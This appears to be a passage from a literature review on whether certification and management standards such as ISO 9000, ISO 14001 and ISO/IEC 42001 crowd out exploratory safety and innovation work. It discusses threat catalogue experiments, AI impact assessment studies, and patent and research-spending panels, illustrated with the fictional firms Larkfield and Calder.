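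The 2023 version of the theory added hypotheses that the two experiments could test, and the results gave them only moderate support. The researchers expected novices to do better work with a specialised catalogue than with a large general one, but the specialised catalogue did better only in how useful the novices thought it was. They also expected security experts to do better with a catalogue than without one. The experts with catalogues did get better grades, but they did not rate the method as more useful or easier to use. The results did not support the hypothesis that air traffic specialists with a catalogue would match security experts without one.

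The professionals' remarks suggest how a list might narrow a search. One participant who worked without a catalogue watched colleagues get lost in the pages of the general one and keep coming up with "the same two or three items". Another found that picking controls was mechanical once he had identified a threat in a catalogue. That saves time, but someone working this way isn't looking for better controls. Several experts preferred to write down their own ideas before opening the catalogue.

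At Larkfield, it could matter whether engineers list their own concerns before or after reading a catalogue. If the engineer who suspects that the software marks down career breaks writes this down before going through Annex C of ISO/IEC 42001, the annex can only add to her list. If she starts with the annex, she may spend the afternoon matching its entries to the product and never get round to her own suspicion. None of the catalogue experiments compared the two orders, though this would be easy to do. Experience may also matter for whole organisations, since compliance seems to affect hospitals differently depending on how mature their security programmes are.

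### Copying from an example

Design fixation is psychologists' term for the tendency to stay close to what one has just seen. In 1991 David Jansson and Steven Smith asked engineering students and professional designers to sketch solutions to simple problems, such as a spill-proof coffee cup. Participants who first saw a flawed example reproduced more of its features than the others did, including features that the instructions had ruled out.

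A threat catalogue is less likely to cause design fixation than a single drawing, because it offers many entries and copying a real threat from it is not a mistake. A finished impact assessment handed out as a model is much closer to Jansson and Smith's example. If it leaves out a group of people who could be harmed, later teams may leave out the same group. The firm in Adler and Borys's study that put its best past document into its manual ran this risk, although the competition to replace that document would have reduced the risk.

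People also think narrowly when they have no example. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI*, asked people to think of harms that health applications could cause. Some first read short, AI-written stories about patients and doctors using such systems. Among those who read no stories, 79.1% of responses concerned privacy or well-being. The story readers spread their answers more evenly over 17 types of harm. This doesn't show that they found new types of harm, since all 17 were already on the researchers' list. But the result weakens the assumption that people without a template consider a wide range of harms. If Larkfield's engineers would otherwise think only of privacy, almost any prompt could broaden their search.

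### Templates and taxonomies for AI harms

Researchers have now run experiments on AI impact assessment, though these mostly test software that contains a list rather than the list itself. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) reports on ten workshops with 54 people. Teams listed the benefits and risks of an AI system and proposed ways to reduce the risks. Some had an AI assistant, which the researchers had given a six-category risk taxonomy from DeepMind so that it could point out areas a team had missed.

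For a companion chatbot, teams with the assistant listed 96 risks, compared with 80 for teams without it. Raters also judged the assisted teams' risks more plausible and more severe. Average novelty, scored from 1 (mundane) to 3 (imaginative), was almost the same, at 1.83 with the assistant and 1.80 without. For a system that allocates donor kidneys, the assistant made little difference to the number of risks (46 against 42) or their novelty, but it did produce risks that were more specific to that system.

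These results don't fit a simple account of either crowding out or inspiration. The teams found more risks, and those risks were about as imaginative on average, so the teams probably also found a few more imaginative ones in total. There was only one workshop for each combination of brainstorming method and assistance, so the chatbot figures compare just three teams with three others, and one talkative team could have produced the 16 extra risks.

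The content of the teams' ideas may be more informative than the quantity. Govers and colleagues noticed that the risks people thought of themselves tended to be about whole systems and long periods, while the assistant's suggestions mostly concerned what the model could or couldn't do. Participants seemed aware that the assistant might steer them. Several teams held off using it until they had ideas of their own, and fewer than a quarter of the final ideas came directly from it. One participant admitted that people became "less critical of what the tool said" when time ran short. A safety team filling in a template the week before an audit would be in much the same position.

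Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Privy*, tested a template more directly. They asked 24 people who worked on AI products, none of them privacy experts, to assess the privacy risks of a meeting assistant or a social media feature. Half filled in a fixed worksheet, and half used a version with suggestions from a language model. Thirteen privacy experts then graded the assessments without knowing which version each participant had used. On a six-point scale, the experts rated the risks from the fixed worksheet 4.06 for relevance and 4.49 for severity, and those from the language model version 5.09 and 5.46.

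The worksheet thus helped non-experts produce work that specialists found acceptable, and a more responsive tool did better. But both groups had to choose three risks from the same taxonomy of twelve types, and a participant who thought of a thirteenth had no place to record it. Because nobody worked without the taxonomy, the experiment can show which version of a template works better but not whether templates displace other ideas.

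Measuring what a threat list misses is easier than measuring how it affects the people who use it. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) built a taxonomy of AI harms from social media posts alone, then compared it with the expert-compiled MIT AI Risk taxonomy. The posts described harms that the MIT taxonomy lacked, including people's grief when a company discontinues their AI companion and the extra work for staff when an employer adopts AI too early. The MIT taxonomy also covered topics that the posts did not mention, including weapons development and the difficulty of interpreting models. An analyst who used only one of the taxonomies would have missed real risks, so a firm has good reason to keep looking for other harms after it has gone through the official list.

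### Graders and the missing auditor

All these experiments depend on somebody's judgement of what makes a good risk assessment, and some of the scales favour familiar risks. Lee and colleagues asked their experts whether they could imagine writing a similar assessment themselves, and treated agreement as a sign of quality. An expert who met a sound but unfamiliar risk might say no. The air traffic graders used a scale that rewarded threats specific to the remote tower, which is better for this purpose, and one grader also rewarded originality. He rated one analysis excellent because, in his view, it was the only one with a threat relating to air traffic itself, the loss of safe distance between aircraft, which fourteen other air traffic professionals had not listed. The scale still gave no credit for identifying threats that were not in the catalogue.

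This omission could hide crowding out completely. Suppose Larkfield's engineers record twelve valid threats when they have a list, eleven of them taken from it. Without the list they record eight, four of which appear on no list. A grader would probably prefer the twelve, and would be right to if the firm had been doing very little before. But the firm would have lost three threats that no competitor or standards body is likely to point out. Researchers could detect this by counting the valid threats that are not on the list and comparing that number between people with and without the list.

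The experiments also lack most of the conditions that the theories of displacement rely on. Experiments of this kind rarely last as long as two days; the AI workshops took under two hours and the privacy sessions ninety minutes. No participant could lose a certificate, and no manager had to choose between preparing records for an auditor and pursuing an engineer's hunch. So the experiments can't test Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument about rewards, or the idea that a pass mark lets firms stop early. They also didn't bring anyone back a year later to use the same catalogue again. By the third annual review, Larkfield's engineers might know the list so well that they finish it in an hour and spend the rest of the day on what it leaves out, or they might equally have come to regard that hour as the whole job.

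## Patent and research records of firms certified for quality management

Researchers have used patents and company accounts to study the effects of ISO 9000. Unlike the catalogue experiments, these records cover firms that held certificates for years and had to satisfy auditors repeatedly. But they cover product inventions and research budgets, so they are only indirect evidence about safety work at a firm like Larkfield.

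### How much of a patent is old knowledge

Benner and Tushman (2002), in *Process management and technological innovation*, tested their theory that quality programmes favour refinement over exploration. They followed paint and photography firms from 1980 to 1999. According to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school publication, they chose these industries because they were so different. Photography was moving from chemical film to digital technology, while paint makers concentrated on cutting costs and reducing solvents. Benner and Tushman compared each firm's number of ISO 9000 certificates with how far its patents built on knowledge from its earlier ones. Large companies often certify their sites separately, so the number of certificates roughly indicates how widely a firm had adopted the programme.

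Patents cite earlier patents, and researchers use these citations to estimate where an invention's knowledge came from. A simple measure of a patent's reliance on old knowledge is the share of its citations that go to patents the firm owns or has cited before. Suppose Calder, a fictional film manufacturer, patents a coating and cites ten earlier patents. Calder owns three of them and cited a fourth, owned by a competitor, in another patent two years ago. It had never cited the other six, so the coating scores 40%. A digital sensor with ten unfamiliar citations would score 0%, and a slightly thinner coating with nine familiar citations out of ten would score 90%.

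In both the photography and paint industries, firms with more quality management certificates obtained more patents that built on their existing knowledge, and these made up a larger share of their patents. In photography, having more certificates was also associated with a significant fall in the number of patents based entirely on knowledge new to the firm. The pattern in paint was similar but weaker.

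The fall in photography is the most important of these results, because a rising share of familiar patents would not by itself establish crowding out. If Calder went from ten familiar and ten unfamiliar patents a year to twenty familiar and ten unfamiliar, the familiar share would rise from a half to two thirds, but Calder would be exploring as much as before.

In photography, the losses also extended beyond the boldest inventions. Patents that relied on old knowledge for up to nearly 40% of their content gave way to patents that relied on it for 80% or more. Calder's coating, at 40%, already drew substantially on old knowledge. At Larkfield, the equivalent might be adapting the paired-application test to detect bias against career breaks by changing the dates of employment instead of the name. If certification affected safety work as it seems to have affected photography patents, Larkfield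 would lose tests adapted from existing methods, like this one, as well as tests it had to build from nothing.

Citations are an imperfect record of what inventors knew, since companies also add them for legal and strategic reasons. If a quality programme improves Calder's records, its staff may also find its old patents more easily and cite them more often. One such citation would remove a patent from the "entirely new" group even if the research had not changed. Better records are a less convincing explanation for the rest of the shift, because the coating patent would need twenty additional familiar citations to raise their share from 40% to 80%.

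Each patent adds to a firm's stock of familiar knowledge, and firms also accumulated certificates during the 1990s. The result therefore depends on how well the statistical model separates the effect of certification from the effects of firms growing older and larger.

### Slower into digital photography

*Dynamic or static capabilities?* (Benner, 2009) looks at new products instead of patents, which avoids the problems with citations. It covers a decade in which photography moved from silver-halide film to digital technology while ISO 9000 spread through the industry. Benner used models that follow each firm over time and hazard models, which estimate how likely a firm is to take a step at a given time if it hasn't already. Greater use of ISO 9000 practices was associated with a weaker response to new generations of digital technology. The association was stronger for firms already established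 in film than for firms that entered from other industries.

This fits the earlier finding on patents, but certification may not be the cause. A company that believed in the future of film might have expanded its film factories, certified them, and launched fewer digital cameras. That could also explain why the effect was larger among incumbents, which had the film factories. Separating the certificates of film plants from those of digital divisions would help test this. If digital divisions launched fewer products after their own certification, a commitment to film would be a poor explanation.

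Benner and Tushman also recall that 3M and Motorola struggled to innovate after adopting Six Sigma, a programme for reducing defects by measuring processes closely. They note that such anecdotes can't establish that Six Sigma was the cause. Six Sigma also differs from ISO 9000 in relying on trained specialists within the firm rather than a certificate from outside auditors.

AI developers probably have more in common with photography firms in the 1990s than with paint makers, because AI products and the methods for testing them change quickly. However, a firm can be slow to respond to a new technology without being slow to respond to a new hazard. For example, it might launch a digital camera late because it was testing the battery. The photography results would be worrying for safety if the same habits also delayed new tests, but neither study measured this.

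### Research spending after the first certificate

Evidence from research budgets supports the opposite conclusion. Yiu, Lam and Yeung (2021), in *Process Institutionalization Crowds Out Innovativeness*, began with the 266 manufacturers in the 1987 S&P 500, an index of large US companies. They searched company reports, websites and news articles for each firm's first ISO 9000 certificate between 1987 and 2017, and found one for 123 firms. Missing data reduced the sample to 114 firms, with 3,172 annual observations of these firms in total.

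They measured research intensity, meaning research and development spending as a percentage of sales, one year after the other variables. Their model compares each firm with its own past and subtracts changes common to all firms in a given year. It also controls for firm size, age, debt, labour intensity and dividends.

Research intensity was 0.41 percentage points higher after certification, a difference statistically significant at the 1% level. The sample average was 4.3%, so this is an increase of almost a tenth. For a firm with the sample's average sales of $11.5 billion, it would mean about $47 million more in research spending a year.

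Yiu and colleagues then let the effect vary with business conditions. In their full model, the change in research intensity after certification is

0.368 − 0.610R − 9.350M + 0.883S

R is 1 in a recession year and 0 otherwise. M measures how irregularly the industry's sales moved over five years. S, labeled operational slack, is the value of a firm's property, plant and equipment divided by its sales.

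The 0.368 is the effect when M and S are both zero, which describes a manufacturer with no buildings or machines in a perfectly steady market. It is significant only at the 10% level, which makes the result look fragile, but putting the sample's averages into the formula (M = 0.023 and S = 0.319) gives more realistic figures.

| Conditions | Change in research intensity, in percentage points |
|---|---|
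| Ordinary year, average market and slack | +0.43 |
| Recession year, average market and slack | −0.18 |
| Ordinary year, market fluctuation one standard deviation above average | +0.27 |
| Ordinary year, slack one standard deviation above average | +0.64 |

The recession figure is the least certain, because the estimate of −0.610 is significant only at the 10% level, while the estimates for market fluctuation and slack are significant at the 5% level.

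Yiu and colleagues take this pattern as a sign that certified firms notice changes in their surroundings and adjust research spending prudently. Benner and Tushman would probably find it less reassuring, because in their theory a firm needs exploration most when its market is changing, which is when the estimated benefit of certification shrinks. A safety team whose budget grew in good years and shrank in turbulent ones would similarly have less to spend on exploration when it needed it most.

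Research intensity can also rise without any additional research. A firm with $1,000 million in sales that spends $40 million on research has an intensity of 4%. If its sales fall to $907 million, its intensity rises to 4.41%, an increase as large as the one Yiu and colleagues attribute to certification. The measure of slack also has sales in its denominator, so a fall in sales can raise both figures. The one-year gap between the two measurements reduces this problem but does not remove it if sales stay low.

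### When every firm is eventually certified

Yiu and colleagues left out the 143 manufacturers for which they found no certificate, because comparing a firm with its own past can't measure the effect of certification if the firm never certified. Those firms could still have shown how research spending changed over the same years without a certificate. Without them, the study could compare newly certified firms only with firms that had certified earlier or would certify later. By the end of 1999, 93 of the 123 firms had their first certificate, so the comparison group for a firm that certified in 2004 consisted mostly of firms that had certified at least four years earlier.

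Firms start at different times, a pattern called staggered adoption. This can bias the estimate if the effect of a certificate grows or fades. Suppose two firms would each spend 4% of sales on research in every period without a certificate. Suppose also that certification lowers this by 0.2 percentage points in its first period and by 1 point in its second, roughly as one would expect if routines slowly displaced research.

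| Firm | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early adopter, certified from period 2 | 4.0% | 3.8% | 3.0% |
| Late adopter, certified from period 3 | 4.0% | 4.0% | 3.8% |

Between periods 1 and 2, the early adopter's research intensity falls by 0.2 points while the late adopter's stays level, so comparing the two correctly gives an effect of −0.2. Between periods 2 and 3, the late adopter's intensity falls by 0.2 points after certification, but the early adopter's falls by 0.8. Using the early adopter as the benchmark therefore makes certification appear to raise the late adopter's intensity by 0.6 points.

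A standard regression with firm and year effects averages −0.2 and +0.6, which gives an estimated increase in research intensity of 0.2 points, even though certification lowered research intensity at both firms. If certification had instead brought a growing benefit, the same calculation could have made it look harmful. The bias could therefore have made the result of Yiu and colleagues too high or too low, and their published averages aren't enough to tell which.

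A reanalysis could compare newly certified firms only with firms that had not yet certified, and estimate the effect separately for each year after certification. It could also include the 143 omitted firms, although some of them may have held certificates that no news outlet reported.

The certificate variable is rather crude in two other ways. Yiu and colleagues counted a firm as certified from its first certificate, so a company with one certified factory looks the same as one that had certified all its sites. This matters because the average firm in their sample had about 44,500 employees and could have had many sites. They also counted a firm as certified even if it later gave up its certificate. Benner and Tushman instead counted certificates, which distinguishes a firm that tried ISO 9000 at one site from one that adopted it everywhere. If only widespread adoption displaces exploration,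 their study was more likely to detect the effect.

### Certificates and patents in 81 countries

National figures seem to support the more optimistic view. Wayoro, Nonguierma and Parkouda (2024), in *Two Sides Of The Same Coin*, compared ISO 9001 certificates with residents' patent applications in 81 countries from 1993 to 2019. All three work for the Standards Council of Canada, which has an interest in the answer. Their models control for the previous year's patents, research spending, population and schooling. They report that doubling a country's certificates goes with 1.3% to 2.2% more patent applications, depending on the statistical method. The higher estimate is significant at the 5% level, the lower one only at the 10% level.

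These percentages are slightly too high for a true doubling. In the model with the higher estimate, a 1% increase in certificates goes with a 0.022% increase in patents, so doubling the certificates multiplies patents by 2 to the power of 0.022, or about 1.015, a 1.5% increase. The same calculation gives 0.9% for the lower estimate. Both figures are for a single year, but in the models most of one year's patenting carries over into the next. If the certificates stayed doubled, patents would eventually rise by about 7% in one model and 23% in the other, so the long-run effect is very uncertain.

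Wayoro and colleagues found that the relationship was positive in the 37 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, but found no significant effect in the 44 other countries they studied.

Even a precise national estimate could not show whether certification affects innovation within firms. Suppose a country's film manufacturers obtain certificates and then file ten fewer patents a year, while its drug companies, none of which is certified, file thirty more. Certificates and patents would both rise nationally, even though the certified firms file fewer patents than before.

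One explanation that Wayoro and colleagues offer is that certified firms may perform better and broaden the tax base, and that governments may then spend the revenue on research. In that case certification would increase a country's patents through work done in universities or other companies, even if the certified firms themselves invented no more than before.

Patent counts also don't distinguish exploration from refinement. Benner told Knowledge at Wharton that a firm applying process management to its patenting might judge its success by the number of applications. It could then end up with more patents, each less innovative. Wayoro and colleagues did not divide patents by type or by citations, so this would appear in their figures as an increase in innovation.

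### Why the studies disagree

Manders, de Vries and Blind (2015), in *ISO 9001 and product innovation*, reviewed the literature and found its conclusions partly contradictory. They propose that the standard's effect on product innovation depends on how fully a firm adopts it, why it does so and how much it uses the certificate as a signal to outsiders. They also expect the effect to differ by sector, region, firm size and edition of the standard. These are proposals for future research, but some could explain the contradictory findings.

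Changes to the standard between editions could plausibly explain why the two studies differ. Benner and Tushman's patent data end in 1999, so they cover only the 1987 and 1994 editions. Knowledge at Wharton sums up the older approach as "Document what you do and do what you document." The 2000 edition added continual improvement, and the 2015 edition added a requirement to identify and control risks. The data of Yiu and colleagues run to 2017 and include many years under these later editions. If the early editions constrained exploration more, both studies could be right about their own periods.

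ISO/IEC 42001 resembles the later editions of ISO 9001, since it also requires continual improvement and risk assessment. The results from the 1990s might therefore exaggerate the danger for AI firms. The national figures don't show whether they do. Wayoro and colleagues found fewer patents than their model would otherwise predict in the years of the 2008 and 2015 editions, but their variables only mark the periods 2008–2014 and 2015–2019, so they would also capture the effects of the financial crisis and anything else that affected patenting in those years.

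Innovation may also affect whether firms stay certified. Clougherty and Grajek (2022), in *Decertification in quality-management standards by incrementally and radically innovative organizations*, used World Bank surveys of business sites in 50 countries from 2003 to 2017, with up to 1,755 observations of whether a site renewed its certificate. They found that innovative organisations tended to keep their certificates, but that radical innovators were more likely to give them up than incremental innovators.

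This means certified firms could come to look less exploratory even if the standard changed nobody's behaviour. For example, if 20 of 100 certified firms are radical innovators, and ten of those leave while every other firm stays, the share of radical innovators falls from 20% to 11% without any firm exploring less. But the ten may have left because certification hindered their work, which would itself be a sign of crowding out. Researchers would have to find out what those firms did before and after they withdrew.

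### More research, less of it new

The results on spending and patents could both be right, even for the same firm. Yiu and colleagues treat all research spending as exploration, but a research department can spend most of its budget on refining existing products. Suppose Calder's sales stay at $1,000 million. Before certification, it spends 4.3% of sales on research and 30% of that on ideas new to the firm. Afterwards, it spends 4.7% on research but only 20% of that on new ideas. Its research spending rises from $43 million to $47 million, while its spending on new ideas falls from $12.9 million to $9.4 million.

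| | Before certification | After certification |
|---|---|---|
| Total research | $43.0 million | $47.0 million |
| Refinement | $30.1 million | $37.6 million |
| Exploration | $12.9 million | $9.4 million |

Calder's research spending rises by about 9%, while its spending on exploration falls by 27%. Exploration spending would not have fallen if its share of the larger budget had stayed above about 27%. The shares are invented, and the real firms may have increased both kinds of research. Yiu and colleagues suggest patents as a measure for future work. Researchers could track research budgets and patent novelty in the same firms before and after certification to see whether this pattern occurs.

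A larger safety budget at Larkfield would be equally ambiguous. After certification, the firm might hire two people to run its existing tests on more job categories. Its safety spending would rise, and applicants might well benefit, even if nobody had devised a new test.

Fitzgerald, Balsmeier and colleagues (2019) found that innovative firms focused on refining existing knowledge (exploitation) tended to have better short-term operating results than those focused on exploration. Refinement probably has similar benefits in safety work on well-understood hazards.

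## Environmental certification and green innovation in company panels

Research on environmental certification is a closer parallel to AI safety work than research on quality certification, because many of the inventions it counts reduce harm. A better filter for factory fumes protects people outside the firm, as a test for biased rankings would at Larkfield, whereas a new film coating mainly benefits the manufacturer and its customers. Like ISO/IEC 42001, the environmental standard ISO 14001 also lets firms set their own targets.

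Most of the evidence comes from panels, which follow the same firms over several years. Certified firms usually innovate more. Far fewer researchers have measured what the inventions achieve, and the most direct study found that inventions from certified firms achieved less.

### More patents after certification

He and Shen (2017), in *ISO 14001 Certification and Corporate Technological Innovation*, followed 770 companies listed on Chinese stock exchanges from 2005 to 2014, with 7,670 annual observations. They matched the companies and their subsidiaries to records from China's patent office. They used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in certified firms' patenting with the change in other firms' patenting over the same years.

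He and Shen concluded that certification led to more patents. Two further checks supported this. They matched certified firms with similar uncertified ones, and they used an instrument, which is a factor that affects a firm's patents only by affecting whether it seeks a certificate. Their explanation is that certified firms waste fewer resources, build up research skills and commit more money to long-term goals. This explanation is close to Porter's argument, and the increase in patents is the opposite of what one would expect if preparing for audits took time away from research.

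But He and Shen counted patents of every kind, not only green ones. Their result therefore suggests that environmental audits did not hold back Chinese firms' research in general, but it does not show whether the firms found new ways to reduce pollution. The earlier studies that He and Shen review had mixed findings. Wagner (2007) found that German manufacturers with more developed environmental management systems did more environmental innovation but obtained fewer patents overall, so the environmental work may have displaced other research. Carrión-Flores and colleagues (2013) found that American industries that took part in a voluntary pollution programme obtained more environmental patents in the short run and fewer in the long run.

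The largest European panel covers 30,439 firms in 24 countries from 2003 to 2012. Montobbio and Solito used it in *Does the Eco Management and Audit Scheme foster Innovation in European Firms?* to study the Eco-Management and Audit Scheme (EMAS), an EU environmental scheme that requires firms to publish their environmental performance every year. They compared each firm with its own past and found that EMAS firms obtained about 21% to 30% more patents, depending on the model's other controls.

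The number of firms makes this estimate look more secure than it is. Only about a tenth of them had any patents, and a comparison of each firm with its own past can't use a firm whose patent count is always zero. The estimate also depends heavily on the 810 firms that joined EMAS during the period. If these patented as often as EMAS firms in general, fewer than 200 of them had any patents.

The estimated effect on green patents was about as large but not statistically significant in the main model. Montobbio and Solito found few green patents in their sample, partly because they had to match firms to patents by name and probably missed some. Their evidence is therefore stronger for an increase in innovation generally than for an increase in environmental innovation.

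They also used the number of private EMAS verifiers in each country as an instrument for registration. Verifiers promote the scheme to local firms, so a country with more of them should have more registrations. Using this instrument raised the estimated increase in patents to 82%, although the figure shrank when they added controls for country and sector trends. The method only works if countries with many verifiers don't patent more for some other reason. That is doubtful, since a country with a strong engineering industry could easily have many verifiers and many patents.

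When Montobbio and Solito divided the firms by sector, they found that patents increased in low-technology manufacturing and services but not in high-technology manufacturing. They suggest that firms with little research of their own gain most from the routines and outside knowledge that EMAS brings. This fits the expectation that laggards benefit more than leaders. Frontier AI developers do a great deal of research, so on this evidence they would have less to gain, though the lack of a benefit in high-technology firms is not evidence of harm.

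### Green products and years of certification

*Internalization of Management Systems and Eco-Product Innovation* (Hernandez-Vivanco, Calleja-Blanco and Bernardo, 2026) studied products instead of patents. It tracked 2,769 firms in Europe and Asia from 2006 to 2019, recording whether each firm reported designing or using products with environmental features and whether it held certificates for ISO 9001, ISO 14001 and ISO 45001, a standard for health and safety at work.

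| Certificates held | Change in the probability of reporting green products, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| ISO 14001 only | +9.1 |
| ISO 14001 and ISO 9001 | +11.9 |
| ISO 14001 and ISO 45001 | +11.2 |
| All three | +12.4 |
| ISO 9001 only | +2.6 (not significant) |
| ISO 45001 only | +2.0 (not significant) |
| ISO 9001 and ISO 45001 | +2.6 (not significant) |

The changes are relative to firms with no certificate. They suggest that the subject of a standard matters, and that firms get environmental innovation from an environmental standard rather than from management systems in general. If so, a certificate in information security might do little to help Larkfield develop tests for bias. But the contrast depends somewhat on the model. Before Hernandez-Vivanco and colleagues allowed the effect of time to rise and then fall, ISO 9001 alone was associated with an increase of about 6 points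 and ISO 45001 alone with about 5, both significant.

The probability of reporting green products rose until about the ninth year of certification and then declined. Hernandez-Vivanco and colleagues explain this as a life cycle in which firms learn to use the system, reach maturity, and eventually let their skills erode while keeping the certificate. Case studies of ISO 14001 also describe firms that treat the standard largely as a ceremony.

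The decline is small compared with the rise. The published coefficients imply that a firm in its fourteenth year was still much more likely to report green products than a firm in its first. When Hernandez-Vivanco and colleagues looked separately at the design and the use of green products, the late decline was not significant for either. The count of years also stops at fourteen, the length of the data, so it probably starts when a firm's data begin. A firm certified in 1998 could then appear newly certified in 2006.

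A yes-or-no answer is also a crude measure of innovation. A firm could launch one low-energy appliance, sell it unchanged for ten years and answer yes every year. Its answer would still be yes if it went from one green product to fifty. Similarly, if Larkfield reported each year only whether it had a test for bias, its answer would be the same whether it had invented five new tests or none.

### What green patents achieved

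In *Innovation vs. Standardization*, Valero-Gil, Surroca and colleagues (2023) asked whether green inventions improve a firm's environmental performance, and whether ISO 14001 certification strengthens or weakens that effect. They expected certification to strengthen it because, drawing on Zollo and Winter, they reasoned that the standard would help staff accumulate, share and record experience, so that the firm could make better use of its inventions.

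The researchers studied 266 large companies in 13 polluting industries, headquartered in seven rich countries. They used annual data from 2014 to 2016, giving 798 observations. They identified 2,231 green patents that the companies filed in those years, covering technologies such as renewable energy and energy-efficient buildings. They measured green innovation by multiplying a firm's number of green patents by a score from 0 to 4 for how often later patents cited them, so that influential inventions counted for more.

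The outcome was an environmental performance rating from Sustainalytics, which rates companies for investors. Sustainalytics ranks each company against others in its industry on a scale from 0 to 100, using 56 indicators. These cover emissions and resource use, but also policies, programmes and environmental controversies.

Certified firms differ from others in many ways, so Valero-Gil and colleagues worked in two stages. They first estimated each firm's probability of holding an ISO 14001 certificate, partly from how common certificates were among other firms in its industry. They then used this probability, P, in place of the certificate itself. In the second stage, each additional unit of the patent measure changed the performance rating by

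0.282 − 0.351P

A firm with a 20% probability of certification thus gained about 0.21 points per unit, a firm at 50% gained about 0.11, and a firm at 80% gained almost nothing. The researchers' graph uses a different scale for patents, and its slope is 5.33 for firms unlikely to be certified and 1.79 for firms likely to be. Green patents were associated with better performance in both groups, but the association was only about a third as strong among firms likely to be certified.

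This does not mean that certified firms had worse environmental records. Certification also had a direct association with performance, and taking the two together, moving from no chance of certification to certainty changed the rating by

8.782 − 0.351G

where G is the firm's patent measure. The result is positive until G reaches about 25. The average firm had a G of about 9, so the model predicts a rating between 5 and 6 points higher with certification. Only firms with a lot of influential green patents would have had a lower rating.

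### How far to trust the result

The interaction estimate of −0.351 (p = 0.047) is imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.70, twice the estimate, to just below zero. P is itself an estimate, so the interval should be wider unless the standard errors account for this.

The Sustainalytics rating also counts certification as one of its indicators, so a firm gains points by holding the certificate. This probably exaggerates the direct benefit of 8.782 more than it affects the interaction. Valero-Gil and colleagues repeated the analysis with two measures of greenhouse gas emissions, which don't have this problem. With both measures, green patents again achieved less where certification was likely, and the interaction was significant at the 5% level. A version that used the share of a firm's sites with a certificate showed the same pattern, although data existed for only 467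 of the 798 observations.

Diminishing returns could produce the same pattern without any harm from certification. Certified firms averaged 14.77 on the patent measure and 66 on the performance rating, while other firms averaged 2.15 and 47. Suppose a firm's first ten units of green patents add 0.3 points each and its next ten only 0.1, certified or not. Certified firms would more often be in the second range, so their patents would appear to achieve less. In a model that gives every unit the same value, this could look like an effect of certification. Adding a squared term for patents would help separate the two explanations.

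The rating also largely concerns a manufacturer's own operations, whereas a patented improvement to a wind turbine mostly reduces emissions at the power companies that buy the turbine. If certified firms patent more products for sale and other firms patent more improvements to their own factories, the slopes would differ for that reason alone.

Valero-Gil and colleagues split their sample in three ways to see where the effect was strongest. They found a significant negative interaction in turbulent industries but not in mature ones, which seems to support Benner and Tushman's theory that standardised processes do the most damage when a field is changing quickly. However, an effect can be significant in one group and not in another even when the difference between the groups is not significant.

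The published interaction was −0.393 in turbulent industries, with a standard error of about 0.16, and −0.065 in mature industries, with a standard error of about 0.42. The difference calculated from these published figures is 0.328, with a standard error of √(0.16² + 0.42²), or about 0.45, so it could easily be due to chance.

| Groups compared | First group | Second group | p-value of the difference |
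|---|---|---|---|
| Turbulent and mature industries | −0.393 | −0.065 | 0.46 |
| Liberal and coordinated market economies | −0.529 | −0.053 | 0.28 |
| Firms with simple and complex structures | −1.227 | −0.323 | 0.04 |

The liberal market economies are the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, where the researchers expected pressure from financial markets to make rigid procedures more harmful. The coordinated ones are Germany, France and Switzerland. Neither this comparison nor the one between industries shows a significant difference. The comparison by firm structure does. The harm was greater in firms that had fewer subsidiaries for their size and collaborated less on green patents. But if none of the three differences were real, at least one would still reach this level of significance about one time in seven.

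The measure of turbulence is also rather indirect. The researchers called an industry turbulent if its share prices moved more than average with the stock market. An industry can have volatile shares and old technology, as mining often does, so even a clear difference would have been weak evidence about fast-changing fields such as AI.

After obtaining the unexpected result, Valero-Gil and colleagues interviewed eight business scholars, nine senior managers and three consultants or auditors. Seventeen of the twenty said that the rigidity and bureaucracy of a standardised system could make it harder to turn green innovation into environmental gains. But the interviewers had shown them the findings and directed them to discuss possible drawbacks, so their agreement is weak confirmation. The interviews are more useful for suggesting a mechanism, in which staff see the required procedures as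 a hassle and become less willing to help the firm develop new capabilities.

### More inventions that each achieve less

The findings on patents and on performance are compatible, because certification could increase the number of inventions while reducing how much each one achieves. This could happen in at least two ways.

The first is harmless. A firm usually pursues its most promising ideas anyway. If ISO 14001 requires it to keep looking for improvements, it will also find smaller ones it would otherwise have ignored. Adding these minor inventions to the major ones lowers what the average invention achieves.

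In the second, the inventions are as good as before, but the firm uses them less. An engineer who wants to introduce a new process in a certified factory may have to revise the written procedures, retrain staff and update the records that auditors will check. Managers may put this off or introduce the process at only one site. Valero-Gil and colleagues favour this kind of explanation. They borrow the idea of a core rigidity from Leonard-Barton (1992), who observed that management systems that had served a company well could obstruct its newer projects.

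Suppose Calder, the fictional film manufacturer, makes four inventions a year that save 40, 30, 20 and 10 tonnes of solvent. After certification, it makes four more that could each save 5 tonnes.

| | Inventions | Average saving | Total saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before certification | 4 | 25 tonnes | 100 tonnes |
| After, with every invention in full use | 8 | 15 tonnes | 120 tonnes |
| After, with every invention on half the production lines | 8 | 7.5 tonnes | 60 tonnes |

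The number of inventions doubles and the average saving falls in both cases. Calder's neighbours are better off in one case but worse off in the other, where the average falls by more than half and so the total saving falls.

The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of the total effect in the firms that Valero-Gil and colleagues studied. Certified firms had almost seven times as much green patenting by the researchers' measure, and each unit of patenting was associated with about a third as much improvement in performance. Together, these figures suggest that green patents contributed more than twice as much to performance in certified firms as in the others. The certified firms were also much larger, so certification may not have caused the difference in patenting. But the calculation shows that green patents can contribute more in total even when each one contributes much less.

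Evidence on emissions also suggests that certification does not usually make overall performance worse. *Greener standards, cleaner production?* (2025) reports that greater adoption of ISO 14001 was associated with lower energy intensity, lower greenhouse gas emissions and more use of renewable energy. Those gains could have come from routine measures, such as repairing leaks and switching off idle machines, without any invention.

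At Larkfield, the equivalent of an unused invention would be a test for bias against applicants with career breaks that works well but takes a year to enter the official release procedure. A count of new tests would include it from the first day, although it would protect no applicants until the following year. To detect the problem, researchers would need to know when engineers finished each test, when the firm began using it for releases, and how many faults it then caught.

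Long experience with a certificate might make such delays worse. Hernandez-Vivanco and colleagues suggest that the multinationals studied by Valero-Gil and colleagues may have held certificates for so long that their skills had begun to erode. Valero-Gil and colleagues instead expect firms to learn over time to work around the rigidities, but their three years of data are too few to settle this. The data also end before the 2015 edition of ISO 14001, which they believe allows more flexibility, had fully taken effect.

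### Certificates alongside mandatory rules

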